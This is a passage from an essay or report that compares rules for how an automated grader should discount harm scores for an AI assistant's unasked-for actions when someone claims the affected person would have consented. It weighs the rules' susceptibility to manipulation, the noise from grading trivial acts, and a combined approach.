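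| Case | Score if the grader knew everything | No discount | Separate record | Increases only | Capped discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing Mara | 1 | 2 | 2, with a note | 2 | 2 |
| Slighted Mara | 2 | 2 | 2, with a note | 2 | 2 |
| Resigned Mara | 2 | 2 | 2, with a note | 2 | 2 |
| Unwilling Mara | 3 | 2 | 2, with a note | 3 | 2 |
| Mara under anaesthetic | 1 at most | 2 | 2, with a note | 2 | 1 |

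If the grader gives no discount for acceptance, the friend gains nothing from his note, and the grader has no reason to search for convenient conditions. But this rule ignores evidence of whether Mara is willing, so it is too harsh on the assistant when she is and too lenient when she isn't.

Over-grading matters most for trivial acts. Suppose an assistant does 200 small things a week without asking, such as moving a shared meeting by five minutes, and the grader gives each a 0.5. The grades add up to 100, so one incident that deserves an 8 barely changes the weekly total. People who see hundreds of pointless warnings may also stop reading them. The separate-record and increases-only approaches have the same problem. The capped discount does too, because the assistant could usually have asked about the meeting.

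A threshold based on custom would remove many of these small grades. The grader could give a 0 because colleagues ordinarily move meetings by five minutes, without imagining what each of them would have said. The American Law Institute took a similar approach to the crowded bus. An interested party could still exaggerate what is customary, but customs are public, so other people can check the claim.

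The separate record keeps the information that the first rule discards. If Mara later gives her own account, a reviewer can compare it with the friend's claim without undoing a discount. Developers could also use these comparisons to find out how often such claims are true. The drawback is that someone has to read the notes. In a summary that reports only the number, Mara's case will look like the others, even though she was unwilling. A busy manager who reads "would have accepted" in the notes may also discount the harm anyway.

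Allowing only increases protects unwilling Mara best of the four rules, but it makes grades too high on average, just as allowing only decreases makes them too low. If half of all people would accept the act and the grader always knows which half, the average grade is 2.5 instead of 2. The rule also gives people a reason to exaggerate refusals. A rival company might claim that every customer would have objected, so the grader needs to apply the same standard of evidence to claimed refusals as to claimed acceptances.

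The capped discount comes closest to the law on emergencies and to Feinberg's conditions. It is the only rule that gives the assistant credit for helping while Mara is under anaesthetic. But it brings back every opportunity for manipulation, because someone has to decide whether asking was impossible and whether the evidence was strong. The cap limits how much manipulation can lower the score. In the case of the medical file, a 1-point cap would keep the score from falling below 7, even under the most convenient condition, whereas the original formula let it fall from 8 to 2.4.

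A developer can combine these rules by having the grader keep a separate record in every case, raise the grade for a well-supported refusal, and allow the capped discount in emergencies. Mara's friend would then have a reason to give the grader old messages and the names of people who know her, but none of it would lower the grade if he could have asked her.
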